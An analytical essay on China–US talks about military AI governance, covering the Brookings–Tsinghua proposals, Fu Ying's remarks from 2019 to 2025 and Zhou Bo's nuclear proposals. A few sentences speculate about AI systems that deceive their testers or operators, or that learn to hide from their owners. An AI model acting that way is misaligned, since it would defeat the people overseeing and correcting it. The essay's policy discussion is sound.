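The teams moved on to proposals in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team, wrote the main text, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao wrote replies. CISS posted Xiao's reply on 18 November 2025. The paper appeared jointly, but each author speaks only for himself or herself, as in the essays by Fu and Allen.

Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The cause may be technical: an error that engineers can identify, one that they can't, or a signal distorted by natural interference. It may also be a government's decision to use AI against another country's systems, or an accidental or unauthorised use. For example, a solar storm might garble the signals reaching a robot patrol boat, which then fires on a foreign coastguard ship and kills six sailors. The other country might respond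 by sending its own robot boats, which could also fail. Sisson wants rules that make the first failure less likely, and preparations that limit the damage if it happens.

Governments can't regulate everything at once, so they need to decide what comes first. She offers three ways to rank the dangers. The familiar one is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness. She objects that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability, and a different estimate can change the ranking. In a hypothetical example, a targeting error that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this year, and a false missile warning that would kill 100,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each has an expected toll of ten deaths. If the chance of the false warning were 1 in 1,000 instead, its expected toll would be ten times that of the targeting error.

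Governments could instead count the foreseeable ways each kind of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. The count will miss whatever nobody foresaw, and forecasts of deployment go out of date. Sisson concedes there is no reason to trust one method over the others, but she thinks governments should act despite the uncertainty.

Sun would begin with mature systems while watching for immature ones that suddenly become usable. This seems the most practical approach, at least for a first agreement, because officers can test a system that exists. It would leave advanced AI largely to monitoring.

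Kahl takes up verification, which Fu and Allen left out in 2020, and calls it a double problem. Software that can attack a power grid may sit on civilian networks as well as military ones, and a drone with AI looks much like a drone without it. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn how to defeat the drone, so both armies have reason to keep them out. He therefore concentrates on "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even if no larger agreement follows.

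| Subject | Kahl | Sun | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | A shared classification of failures and incidents, and definitions of dangerous acts | Logs that sort errors by type, and regular reports on unexplained ones | Academic discussion of how to rank risks |
| Testing | Exchange of testing principles and documented processes, but no code | Standard, data-based ways to evaluate risk | Exchange of safety principles and best practices |
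| Communication | Notice of exercises involving AI, and set procedures after unintended effects | Notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations | Official channels that stay open in a crisis |
| Human control | Human authorisation for any weapon fired in peacetime or routine encounters | Human approval or supervision in nuclear command and lethal targeting | Talks on how to maintain it |
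| Nuclear weapons | A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's command systems | Better ways to judge whether an activated system is nuclear | The leaders' 2024 statement as a precedent |

The proposals overlap most on communication and on the need for a common way to describe failures. Sun and Kahl both want advance notice, though Sun's version is more demanding. Announcing a deployment tells a rival where to look, so it carries more risk than announcing a military exercise.

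Kahl's proposal for protecting official channels from fakes is unusually concrete. Neither side would use AI to imitate the other's communications, and officials would agree on a way to check that a voice or message was genuine. They could try this out on an ordinary working day. His rule about human authorisation covers only peacetime and routine encounters, such as one aircraft intercepting another. Excluding wartime use makes the rule easier to accept but much less important once fighting starts.

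Sun is more critical of how armies practise human control. He distinguishes systems in which a person approves each action, systems that a person supervises and can stop, and systems that run without approval or supervision. He would allow the last kind for some logistics and reconnaissance but not for nuclear command or for identifying targets in lethal operations. He also says that in many systems the person's role has shrunk to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". This is a good objection to the definition of human control in the glossary he helped to write, because an officer who approves everything has still confirmed each action.

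The sharpest disagreement is over whether agreements require political trust. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She blames much of the mistrust on American export controls and investment restrictions, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and help for developing countries. Sun also thinks technical measures will fail without political trust. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War. The historical record supports him, because states usually negotiate such limits with rivals they distrust. But limits on missiles were easier to verify than limits on AI would be, and Kahl himself considers AI verification very difficult.

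Sun and Xiao both ask for "red lines" but use the term differently. Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers would forbid, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, which each country should mark out and then stop enlarging. The American glossary has no entry for the term, and an official who read only the headings could easily think the two colleagues agreed.

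### The Chinese essays of June 2026

Sun is more cautious in his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He advises the two governments to promote and deepen the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that people must control nuclear weapons, and discuss whether to extend it to other strategic weapons.

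Deepening the principle would mean examining nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems used to monitor nuclear weapons and to order and carry out their release. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and sees possible benefits in using it. He would break the process into steps and look for specific risks in each. For instance, a government might accept AI that sorts satellite images but reject AI that recommends a launch, though Sun himself names no such red line. He also says that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons is unlikely soon, so the experts would have to work from a generic model that might not resemble the real systems.

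Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar writing in the same collection, is franker about competition. He fears that each country will answer the other's new weapons with more of its own until both "win the race but lose security". He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because, in his account, China and the United States both want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not merely to protect what they have. He doesn't name a Chinese weapon that adds to the danger, but he comes closer than Fu did in 2020 to counting China among its causes.

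Qi describes a danger that grows as the use of AI extends from single weapons to nuclear strategy. In single weapons, AI speeds up reconnaissance and strikes, and its effects usually remain limited. When commanders use it to coordinate forces across a region, the fighting may move faster than they can follow. At the nuclear level, AI might help one side find the other's nuclear forces, and a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may feel pressure to launch them early. Leaving the launch decision to a human would not solve this, because AI could already have shaped the warning, analysis and advice that person received. Qi therefore also wants commitments not to use nuclear weapons first.

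His most useful proposal is a smaller one, a channel for the two sides to establish whether a dangerous AI incident was real, local, spreading or faked, without trying to settle who was to blame. A short form would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender was about its cause, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. In the same collection, Dong Ting proposes something similar for fake videos, with a few hours for the governments to consult before they respond politically. Both proposals are compatible with Kahl's, and none requires either country to give up a weapon.

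Hass and Chan think neither government is likely to accept binding limits on military AI at this stage. After 14 rounds, the teams have produced a partly shared vocabulary and a good list of modest proposals, but their published work reports no trial of any of them by the two militaries. Unofficial experts can't order a navy to use a crisis channel, but they could test one in an exercise. They could put Chinese and American players in separate rooms, give them a false report about a robot boat and measure how long it takes to clear it up using Qi's form. If it took six hours, the channel would be too slow for a crisis that could escalate out of control within an hour.

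## Fu Ying on advanced AI since 2019

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks deal mostly with AI that malfunctions or misleads an officer. Fu has also spoken and written about what AI may become, and her tone on that subject has changed. In November 2019 she considered superintelligence far away and worried about what China and the United States might do to each other with AI. By February 2025 she was warning that machines could win. Her advice has stayed almost the same, and she has reused some of the same sentences. She says the two countries should work together on AI because they lead in it.

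### Beijing, November 2019

On 21 November 2019 Fu joined Kissinger and Schmidt on a panel about the challenge that AI poses to humanity. CISS later posted her remarks in Chinese and English, and said both versions came from her own notes. Kissinger had warned that AI could end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. Fu called his argument powerful but didn't pursue it. She said superintelligence was still very distant, although AI already outperformed people at a quickly growing number of specific tasks.

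Fu thought the Chinese and US governments had to decide whether to work together or turn each other into enemies before they could discuss the future of the technology. If they went separate ways, she thought, each might use technology to weaken or even hurt the other. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone through many crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, before they accepted some restraint, and she asked whether China and the United States needed a bigger crisis to find the right path.

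The Cold War is weak support for settling the relationship first because, as Kahl later pointed out to Xiao, the superpowers limited their arsenals while they were still rivals. In May 1972, they signed limits on their missiles while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. The Cold War better illustrates the danger of delay, since the Cuban missile crisis came ten years before those limits.

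Fu also described how much each country depended on the other. American companies led in technology, especially semiconductors. China had the largest market of users, so its companies could improve their algorithms faster. Chinese and American researchers had co-written more than 4,000 papers between 2013 and 2017. If Washington insisted on separating the two economies, she said, China would have to find other partners or develop its own solutions, and American companies would lose influence.

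This is a good argument against cutting off research and trade but a weaker one for military restraint, because two countries can publish thousands of papers together and still build weapons against each other.

Fu pointed out that legislators usually wait until society agrees on what a rule should do, but an AI product needs rules as soon as people start using it. China responded by encouraging its industry and issuing general guidelines. An expert committee had published eight principles, including fairness, privacy and controllability, and the government planned to set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test them in practice.

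### How the Chinese and English versions differ

Fu argued in the same speech that foreigners misread Chinese documents. She said the government's 2017 AI plan, for example, had led Americans to think China wanted to dominate the technology. Versions of her speech differ, which shows how easily such misunderstandings arise.

In Chinese, she gave the plan's full aim for 2030, which was for China's AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall and for the country to become a *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. Fu insisted that the last phrase meant one of the world's centres, not the only one. Chinese has no articles, and *zhuyao* can mean either "main" or "major", so the phrase allows her reading without requiring it. The aim of a world-leading level is harder to play down, because a government that wants to reach that level in all three areas is certainly competing,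 even if several countries can be world-leading at once.

The English text from her notes keeps this aim, as a move "to the forefront". The edited version, which Fu (2019) published as *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* on the website China-US Focus, leaves it out, and there China only becomes "a major innovation center" by 2030. The Americans who had supposedly misread the plan therefore received the least complete account of it. An editor may have cut the words to save space, but they mattered most to her argument.

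Other differences are smaller. Fu warned in Chinese, and in the English version from her notes, that zero-sum thinking would be self-destructive, but the China-US Focus version uses the milder "self-defeating". She said in Chinese that competition in science and industry was unavoidable, but in English only that it was not abnormal. Both English versions also describe new privacy protections in China's Civil Code as adopted. The Chinese text correctly calls them a draft, since China's legislature did not pass the code until May 2020.

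The English is sometimes harsher than the Chinese. The question in the Chinese text is whether the two countries will cooperate or confront each other, and only the English versions use the word "enemies". The differences probably come more from hurried translation and several editors than from a plan to tell foreigners something different. Even so, the Chinese is the better starting point for anyone who wants to know what Fu said about China's ambitions.

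### Paris, February 2025

Fu spoke about AI again at the Paris AI Action Summit, on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Alondra Nelson, a former AI adviser to President Biden. The Tony Blair Institute hosted the event. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) combines what she said on the panel, at a private dinner and in conversations during the summit, so it isn't a transcript of any of them.

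One questioner asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute like the government bodies set up by Britain and others. Fu replied that China had instead founded a network, with government support, because many ministries, research bodies and companies worked on safety and all of them should be able to take part. The network's Chinese name puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order. Her answer explains why a network suits China, but it doesn't help a foreign government that wants to test a dangerous model jointly and needs to know which member has the authority to agree.

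She then said that people in China worry first about the risks from AI's applications, because it has spread quickly into finance, city management, healthcare and research. The government has responded with laws and guidelines that try to balance innovation against risk, and some companies now specialise in AI safety.

They also worry about the development of the technology itself. On this, Fu pointed mainly to diplomacy. China had issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain the same year, and sponsored a UN resolution in 2024 on helping countries build AI capacity. She added that China paid close attention to discussions of AGI risks and that its scientists broadly shared their foreign colleagues' thinking.

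That brief reference to AGI is missing from her newspaper article. Fu wrote in the South China Morning Post on 12 February that China follows discussions on "the risks of generative AI", which means software, already used by millions of people, that produces text, images and the like. The Chinese text, in CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), gives both the abbreviation AGI and the Chinese term for it, so an editor at the newspaper probably expanded the abbreviation wrongly. Fu didn't say when she expected AGI or whether she thought it was close.

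### Geopolitics as a safety risk

Fu's most original idea in Paris was to count geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety. The other two can cause harm directly, as when a faulty medical program kills a patient, even if Beijing and Washington are on good terms. Bad relations cause harm indirectly, when scientists stop comparing results and governments stop warning each other about failures.

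Calling geopolitics a safety problem also has a political use. The interference Fu describes is years of American efforts to block China's technological progress, so if she is right, loosening American controls would make AI safer. An American official would reply that keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military is also a safety measure. The answer may depend on the type of control, a distinction Fu doesn't make. Refusing a visa to a Chinese researcher who wants to attend a safety workshop protects very little, but limiting chips might delay a weapon.

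She illustrated the problem with a chart in which a line showing the exponential rise of technology crosses a line showing China–US relations in the 2020s. The second line is on a "downward trajectory" in the English version but only fluctuates in the Chinese. She evidently means that the need for cooperation is growing while the means for it are shrinking. The crossing itself has no significance, because the lines measure different things and could be made to cross anywhere by changing the scale.

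The Chinese wording has proved more accurate. Relations have both improved and worsened since the first official meeting on AI in May 2024, and two years later the leaders agreed to start a regular dialogue. Fu's advice is also easier to follow if relations fluctuate, since governments can use the good periods to prepare for the bad ones.

She said the United States led in the "virtual world", with the most advanced models and enormous capital behind them, while China led in the real world, where its manufacturers and huge market were putting AI to use. She argued that combining these strengths offered the best path to safe and responsible AI. She had made much the same argument in 2019 about American technology and Chinese users.

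The contrast suggests that both sides could benefit from exchanging what they learn. An American laboratory might be the first to notice that a new model can deceive its testers, and a Chinese hospital chain might be the first to notice that doctors have stopped checking a model's output. But to share these findings, the laboratory would have to reveal what its model can do, and the hospitals would have to admit their mistakes to foreigners. Fu treats the two strengths as complementary and doesn't discuss what either side would lose by sharing.

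### Would the machines win?

Fu says she warned in 2019 that machines might gain the upper hand, but the warning is in neither the Chinese nor the English text of her November remarks. Her later essay on *The Age of AI* recalls the November panel but also omits the warning. In her newspaper article, she linked it to the China Development Forum, a different conference usually held in March, so she may have been remembering another conversation from the same year.

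The versions of the warning also differ on how confident she was and what would cause the disaster. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), a news report on the Paris panel, gives the most unusual version.

| Version | If countries cooperate | What would help the machines |
|---|---|---|
| CISS, in Chinese | It should be possible for people to control the machines | Countries that shut each other out, or even use highly intelligent machines against each other |
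| CISS, in English | People will find a way to control AI | Countries that stay at odds, and even use advanced AI against each other |
| Fu, newspaper article | People should be able to find a way | The same |
| Zhao, news report | China and the United States can always find a way | Countries that are incompatible with each other |
| Xinhua, news report | Only cooperation can rein in AI | Countries that face AI on their own |

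In Xinhua's version the danger is isolation, so countries need to share research. Fu's own texts are mainly about hostility. If that is the danger, countries need to stop using AI against each other, which they could do without sharing anything. The Chinese version is also the most cautious about success, and rightly so, because two friendly governments could still fail to control a system that nobody knows how to control.

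Fu doesn't explain why fighting would help the machines, but there are three possible reasons. If two navies each fear that the other's software will react faster, both may hand decisions to their own software before they have finished testing it. A government whose system has begun to deceive its operators is unlikely to tell an enemy, so the enemy may repeat the mistake. And an AI system trained to hide from a rival's cyber defenders has learned skills that could help it hide from its owners.

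On the other hand, rivalry gives armies a reason to keep tight control. A general who expects a war wants weapons that follow orders, and he may spend more on testing them. Competition probably raises the danger overall, since testing takes time and a rival's progress creates pressure to finish sooner. But that is a judgement about how governments behave under pressure, and Fu offers no case or study to support it.

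### Her disagreement with Bengio over open models

On the Paris panel, Fu and Bengio disagreed about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download, run and alter. People usually call such models open-source, although many are more precisely open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A closed model stays on the company's own computers.

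Fu said that Chinese companies and academics mostly favoured openness. She said it had risks, but it helped people find and repair security flaws sooner and fitted the Chinese belief that AI should benefit ordinary people. She was more worried by the secrecy of some large companies' models. According to Fu, Bengio feared that criminals and other bad actors would misuse open models, though he conceded that openness made problems easier to find. Fu later argued that open models also help to prevent monopolies.

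Her argument about flaws comes from ordinary open-source software, where a programmer finds a mistake in the code, the maintainers correct it, and everyone installs the new version. This works less well for AI models. Outsiders have to find the flaws by testing, because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way programmers read code, and a correction only helps people who choose to install it.

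Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of question makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. If the model is closed, the company can block such questions the same afternoon. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but a terrorist who has already downloaded the old one will still have it, and may retrain it to remove any safeguards.

For that kind of misuse, Bengio has the better argument. Fu's argument is stronger for everyday faults, such as a model that writes insecure code or gives poor answers in Swahili. Thousands of outside users will notice these faults sooner than one company, and nobody has much reason to keep the faulty version. She is also right that outsiders can't easily check the claims of a secretive company, but the company could let independent testers examine a model without releasing it publicly.

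The stakes have grown since Paris. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) describe Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, as the world's largest open-source model and a Chinese contribution to AI governance. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is far too large for a laptop, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

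Whether the model is dangerous depends on what it can do and how easily someone can remove its safeguards, so its size alone doesn't show that it is dangerous. But its release shows that Chinese developers have continued to publish models as the models have grown larger, and they can't reverse a decision to publish. This also complicates the cooperation that Fu wants, because an agreement between Beijing and Washington to limit a capability would not bind anyone who had already downloaded a model that has it.

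### The Horizons essay and its date

Fu's longest text on advanced AI is "Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility", the essay built around *The Age of AI*. It appeared in the international affairs journal Horizons in autumn 2025, according to the contents page of CIRSD's *Horizons Autumn 2025 / Issue No. 32* (2025). Two details suggest that she updated an older draft. She writes that the US government met technology executives "more recently, in May 2023", and that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that month, had "recently" warned that AI might one day control people.

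The draft probably dates from the middle of 2023, though no earlier Chinese version has been found. The date matters because Fu criticises "the sitting U.S. administration" for showing little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. That would refer to Biden's administration in 2023 but Trump's in the autumn of 2025, and Biden's officials held the Geneva meeting in between. Later in the same essay, Fu lists talks with the United States among China's achievements without correcting the earlier complaint.

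In 2019 Fu Ying said that neither China nor the United States could monopolise technological progress, and that if they stopped working together, both would suffer and AI's general progress would pay a price. She repeats this almost word for word in Horizons, but there she says that "humanity will pay the price."

Fu writes that AI currently has no emotions or moral capacity and "does not reflect, fear, or forgive." People who have seen the suffering of war can turn against it, as readers of the *Iliad* and viewers of Picasso's *Guernica* are meant to do, whereas an AI system only pursues the best result under its rules. She concludes that it is dangerous to delegate decisions involving human nature and risk to AI. Her argument is a good reason to be wary of machines that make decisions about war, but it is a little too generous to people, because fear can make a leader strike first as well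 as hold back.

Fu mostly reports other people's views on AI that might escape control. She presents Hinton's warning without saying whether she agrees, then gives Kissinger's more hopeful view that humanity's future is full of potential if people draw clear boundaries and stay rational. Her worry has grown since 2019, but she doesn't say when such AI might arrive or claim that it is imminent.

### The nuclear comparison

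As Fu tells it, the book looks to the Cold War for a model. The two superpowers built weapons that could destroy humanity and claimed that this prevented war. Scholars, including Kissinger, debated the issue for years, and after long negotiations the superpowers set up arms control and ways to verify it. The major powers came to agree that they had to avoid nuclear war at all costs.

This account is more reassuring than the one she gave in Beijing in 2019, in which restraint came after terrifying crises. The Horizons account barely mentions the crises and credits scholars and negotiators. Both are partly true, but they have different implications for AI. Unofficial talks like those between CISS and Brookings could lead to restraint if scholars and negotiators were enough. But if leaders had to be frightened first, they may ignore good proposals until something goes badly wrong. In *The Age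 Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels gives a third explanation, crediting constant contact between the leaders and enough openness for each side to judge the other's intentions and forces.

Fu acknowledges that AI differs from nuclear weapons in its openness. Weapons factories leave physical traces, she writes, but people can develop and run AI programs anywhere they have a networked computer. The book nevertheless calls for a framework for military AI even more sophisticated than the one for nuclear weapons.

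The claim that anyone can develop AI anywhere is too strong for the most advanced systems. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town and that inspectors can find and count. Running a finished model takes far less, as Kimi K3 shows. So the nuclear comparison may hold for training large models but not for using them. An agreement could limit the largest training runs, and inspectors could check compliance at the data centres, but they could not track copies of the finished models. Fu doesn't distinguish between training and use, and doing so would have made her proposal more practical.

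She mentions one concrete aim, writing that the CISS–Brookings project works on norms that would forbid attacks with AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. Her 2020 essay named no such targets. Although the new essay is about nuclear weapons, AI and the responsibility of the two powers, it omits the best example of what she is asking for, Biden and Xi's affirmation in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The omission is another sign that much of the text is older.

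### What she says about Washington and Beijing

Fu complains that *The Age of AI* raises more questions than it answers. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing it for an American military journal, similarly found it vague and poorly researched. Fu also objects that the book's ideas and historical examples are almost all Western, so it barely covers how AI affects developing countries.

The second complaint is fair, judging by Fu's own summary, which mentions Plato, Homer and Picasso. But she doesn't show what other traditions would add. She lists Chinese policies instead of asking, for example, what a Confucian idea of duty implies for a machine that advises officials, or how a country without its own AI companies should protect its data.

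She criticizes Washington more pointedly. Kissinger and his co-authors call for dialogue, she writes, but their appeals "do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position." As evidence, she cites U.S. restrictions on technology for China and a 2021 plan by a national commission on AI to stop other countries from gaining an advantage. She doesn't mention that Schmidt, one of the three authors she praises, chaired that commission.

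So the distinction between wise advisers and a stubborn government is less clear than Fu suggests. Schmidt evidently thought the United States could try to stay ahead of China while talking to it about the dangers. Kissinger also continued to press for talks, in a 2023 article with the Harvard scholar Graham Allison. An American reader could accept most of *The Age of AI* and still support the restrictions Fu condemns.

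She is much less critical of Beijing. China has regulated recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content, and it updated its AI safety framework in September 2025. It planned to issue more than 50 national standards by 2026 and take part in over 20 international ones. She writes that these measures aim to prevent systematic abuse of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields.

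Some of this is a real achievement, since China regulated generative AI while many governments were still discussing it. But a rule on labelling fake videos doesn't stop anyone from designing a missile, and Fu doesn't say which measure would. No rule on her list limits what the Chinese military may build. In 2019 she had at least suggested that China could explain itself better, but the Horizons essay contains no criticism of China.

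### From shared danger to cooperation

All three texts argue that AI endangers everyone and that China and the United States lead in AI, so the two countries should cooperate. Serving officials make the same argument. *傅聪答凤凰：事关人类生存，中美必须在AI问题上合作* (陈 and 江, 2026) quotes Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, as saying that the two countries have no choice but to cooperate, because AI concerns humanity's future and even its survival. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that they had both the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

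They do have a choice, however, and a common interest may not be enough to make them cooperate. In an invented example, each country can either hold back or race. Each scores 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so they have a common interest in holding back together. But a country that holds back while the other races scores 0.

Each country's choice depends on the reward for racing alone. Suppose it is 3, because the leader gains power but may lose control of its own systems. If a country believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Suppose instead that the reward for racing alone is 5, because the leader gains a lasting advantage. The expected reward for racing is then 3*p* + 2, which is always more than 4*p*. Both countries therefore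 race, although both would be better off if neither did.

Fu's warning about AI is therefore essential to her case. If AI would defeat whoever builds it in a hurry, the winner of a race gains little, and the second calculation turns into the first. People who accept the dominance narrative think the winner gains a great deal, so they could agree with Fu about the dangers and still want to race. She does not try to show that a country with a large lead would be unable to use the extra time to make its systems safe, which she would need to do to change their minds.

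Even if she convinced them, each side would still need to be fairly confident it could trust the other. Fu has given different answers to this problem. In 2019 she recommended better translations and quicker explanations. In Paris, according to China Daily, she told journalists, "We prefer cooperation, but there must be mutual respect." CISS's account adds that each country should respect the other's core interests and major concerns. China counts Taiwan among its core interests, so an American arms sale to the island could become a reason to suspend talks on AI.

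Fu's Horizons essay has a better answer, which she takes from Kissinger and his co-authors. Countries can't trust each other absolutely, but even without being friends they can understand each other well enough to share a vocabulary and know each other's red lines. The CISS–Brookings glossaries are a start. But knowing a rival's red lines doesn't show whether the rival respects them itself, and, as in 2020, Fu proposes no way to check.

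Without one, even an offer to talk can look like a trick. At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2026, Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, suggested that Washington might be proposing AI talks as another way to delay China's progress. He had seen no sign that the Americans were slowing their own. 世界新聞網's *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展* also appears to attribute the suspicion to Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, although it reports that he called AI a good example of how the two countries could build a stable relationship. American officials could just as easily suspect that China talks about cooperation to escape export controls while it catches up.

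In her comments on the Munich Security Conference of February 2026, Fu described the disorder in world politics as an opportunity for China to advance technological cooperation and steady its relations with other major powers, according to the summary *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*. The summary contains nothing specific about AI.

The open models she defended in Paris might offer a modest way to begin. Chinese and American testers could each download Kimi K3, run the same tests for dangerous abilities and compare their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, because both would already have the model. If one team found that the model helped with a cyberattack and the other did not, they could repeat the test together and find out why. Each side would learn whether the other tests carefully and reports honestly, and would lose very little if the other did not.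 The tests would not verify anything about either country's secret systems.

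## Retired Chinese officers on military AI

Fu usually begins with the state of relations between Beijing and Washington. The two retired officers, Zhou Bo and Yao Yunzhu, begin with what happens when two armed forces meet at sea and what makes a government willing to send them. Their remarks on AI are short. Zhou tends to mention it between Taiwan and nuclear weapons, and Yao's argument comes from a few sentences at a conference.

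### Zhou's rules for rivals

Zhou, then still a serving officer, raised AI in a New York Times article on 3 February 2020 about how China and the United States could compete and coexist. China Focus' *China and the US* (2020), a short commentary published four days later, assumed that the defence ministry had authorised the article and suggested that it informally reflected the thinking of China's military leaders. The ministry probably did authorise it, but that shows only that the ministry had no objection.

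Zhou wrote that the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War thanks to "a few modest agreements" and their hotlines. He expected China and the United States to need more rules as the PLA caught up with American forces. The two countries already cooperated against pirates and in disaster relief, and the new rules would also have to cover space, cyberspace and AI. Zhou listed AI last, as one more area where two large militaries might get in each other's way. Gregory C. Allen quotes this passage in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

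Zhou had retired by December 2020. In *China and US may be rivals, but cooperation is possible and desirable*, he pointed out that the PLA had made tremendous progress without depending on exchanges with the American military. This is a useful reply to the view that such exchanges mainly benefit China.

*Trust but Talk* (Zhou, 2025), a July 2025 paper for the Toda Peace Institute, sets out Zhou's fullest list of proposals, with sixteen measures. The title adapts Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", which Zhou reads as a polite way of admitting distrust. Like Kahl, and unlike his CISS colleague Xiao, Zhou thinks rivals can reach agreements before they trust each other, and adds that the superpowers even helped to eradicate smallpox together.

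He is less convincing on why the United States and China don't need verification. He argues that Washington and Moscow had to check each other's warheads because they feared a nuclear exchange above all. China has only about 600 warheads, roughly a tenth of the American number by his estimate, so he thinks regular talks should come first. That may be a good reason to postpone an agreement on warheads, but it doesn't apply to AI, because a promise to keep a person in charge means little if nobody can check it.

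Zhou's preference for modest steps probably comes from experience. In 2013 he led a delegation to the Pentagon to discuss the law on freedom of navigation. Both sides brought their best legal experts, but they agreed only that countries should exercise freedom of navigation as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides, and disagreed about what that means.

He also describes decades of naval talks that struggled over *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" in Chinese. The Americans wanted to discuss technical safety matters, such as how far apart ships should stay, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American surveillance near their coast, which they saw as a threat to their security. The Chinese term for "AI safety" contains the same word, so talks on AI could easily run into the same problem. An American delegation might arrive with test results for a faulty targeting program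 and find that the Chinese want to discuss export controls on chips. The word's double meaning also makes Fu's claim that geopolitical interference is a safety risk sound more natural in Chinese.

Three of the sixteen measures require action only from Washington, and none only from Beijing. The United States would conduct fewer naval operations in the South China Sea, give credible assurances about its One China policy, and avoid steps that might convince Beijing that it can never reunify peacefully with Taiwan. The other measures are more even-handed. Zhou wants commanders to train for crises, pilots and sailors to talk directly, and officers to use the 2008 military hotline more often. He cites a Pentagon count of over 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American planes in the two years to autumn 2023, or about one every four days. Direct contact between pilots will become less useful as drones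 take over such flights, because the other aircraft may have no pilot to contact.

### AI and nuclear weapons

In his April 2024 interview, Zhou took Russia's performance in Ukraine as a reminder that warfare had changed, and said China and the United States should keep AI away from nuclear weapons, according to CISS. By July 2025 he was asking for less, "absolute human oversight" of any AI in nuclear command and control. This would let an army use AI to sort satellite images of missile bases for its nuclear commanders if people supervised the work, which a ban would prevent. Zhou may have changed his mind, or CISS may have condensed a longer answer.

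Zhou says the two governments will struggle to discuss even the weaker version because each would first have to explain what its command system looks like. He thinks this "won't happen in the foreseeable future." He also says Beijing might become more willing to hold nuclear talks if its arsenal grew and the gap with the United States narrowed.

Zhou doesn't mention that Xi and Biden had already settled part of the question in November 2024 with their statement on human control. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, describes it as the first such agreement between the two powers. Neither country had to describe its systems, because the principle covers only the final decision. Zhou's oversight would also cover the warnings and analysis leading up to that decision, where secrecy becomes a problem. Nearly a year after the agreement, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the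 Future of Strategic Stability*, still found both countries opaque about the role of AI in NC3.

In the meantime, Zhou would rather discuss no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. China made this promise in 1964, and the United States never has. In *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction* (2024), Zhou argues that nuclear states won't abolish or reduce their arsenals soon, so they should limit how they may use the weapons rather than how many they have. He cites a June 1998 joint declaration in which China and the United States agreed not to target each other with nuclear weapons, though he concedes that it was largely symbolic and impossible to verify.

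The essay doesn't discuss AI, but its approach suits AI in one respect, because AI is so hard to inspect that rules on use may be the only ones available. However, a no-first-use promise would offer little protection against an accident that CSIS describes, in which a Chinese early-warning system with AI mistakenly reports a surprise American attack. China's leaders could start a nuclear war while believing that they were retaliating and keeping their promise. A promise to wait until a warhead had exploded would prevent retaliation for a false alarm, but it would be hard to keep under the pressure to launch early that Qi describes.

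Zhou also wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's critical command and control systems, and perhaps eventually to exchange lists of targets that neither may attack under any circumstances. This would put in writing the off-limits targets that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed in 2020. He models this on 2013 agreements in which Washington and Moscow linked their computer emergency teams, promised to warn each other of cyber exercises and set up a direct hotline. But a rival would learn from a detailed list which networks matter most. Governments could reduce that risk by naming categories, such as early-warning systems, without giving locations.

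Zhou spoke about AI again at Tsinghua in July 2026, after a lecture by Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. Geiss instead suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, to be defined by scientists, and hoped that China and the United States would take it up. Zhou said that the two countries, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

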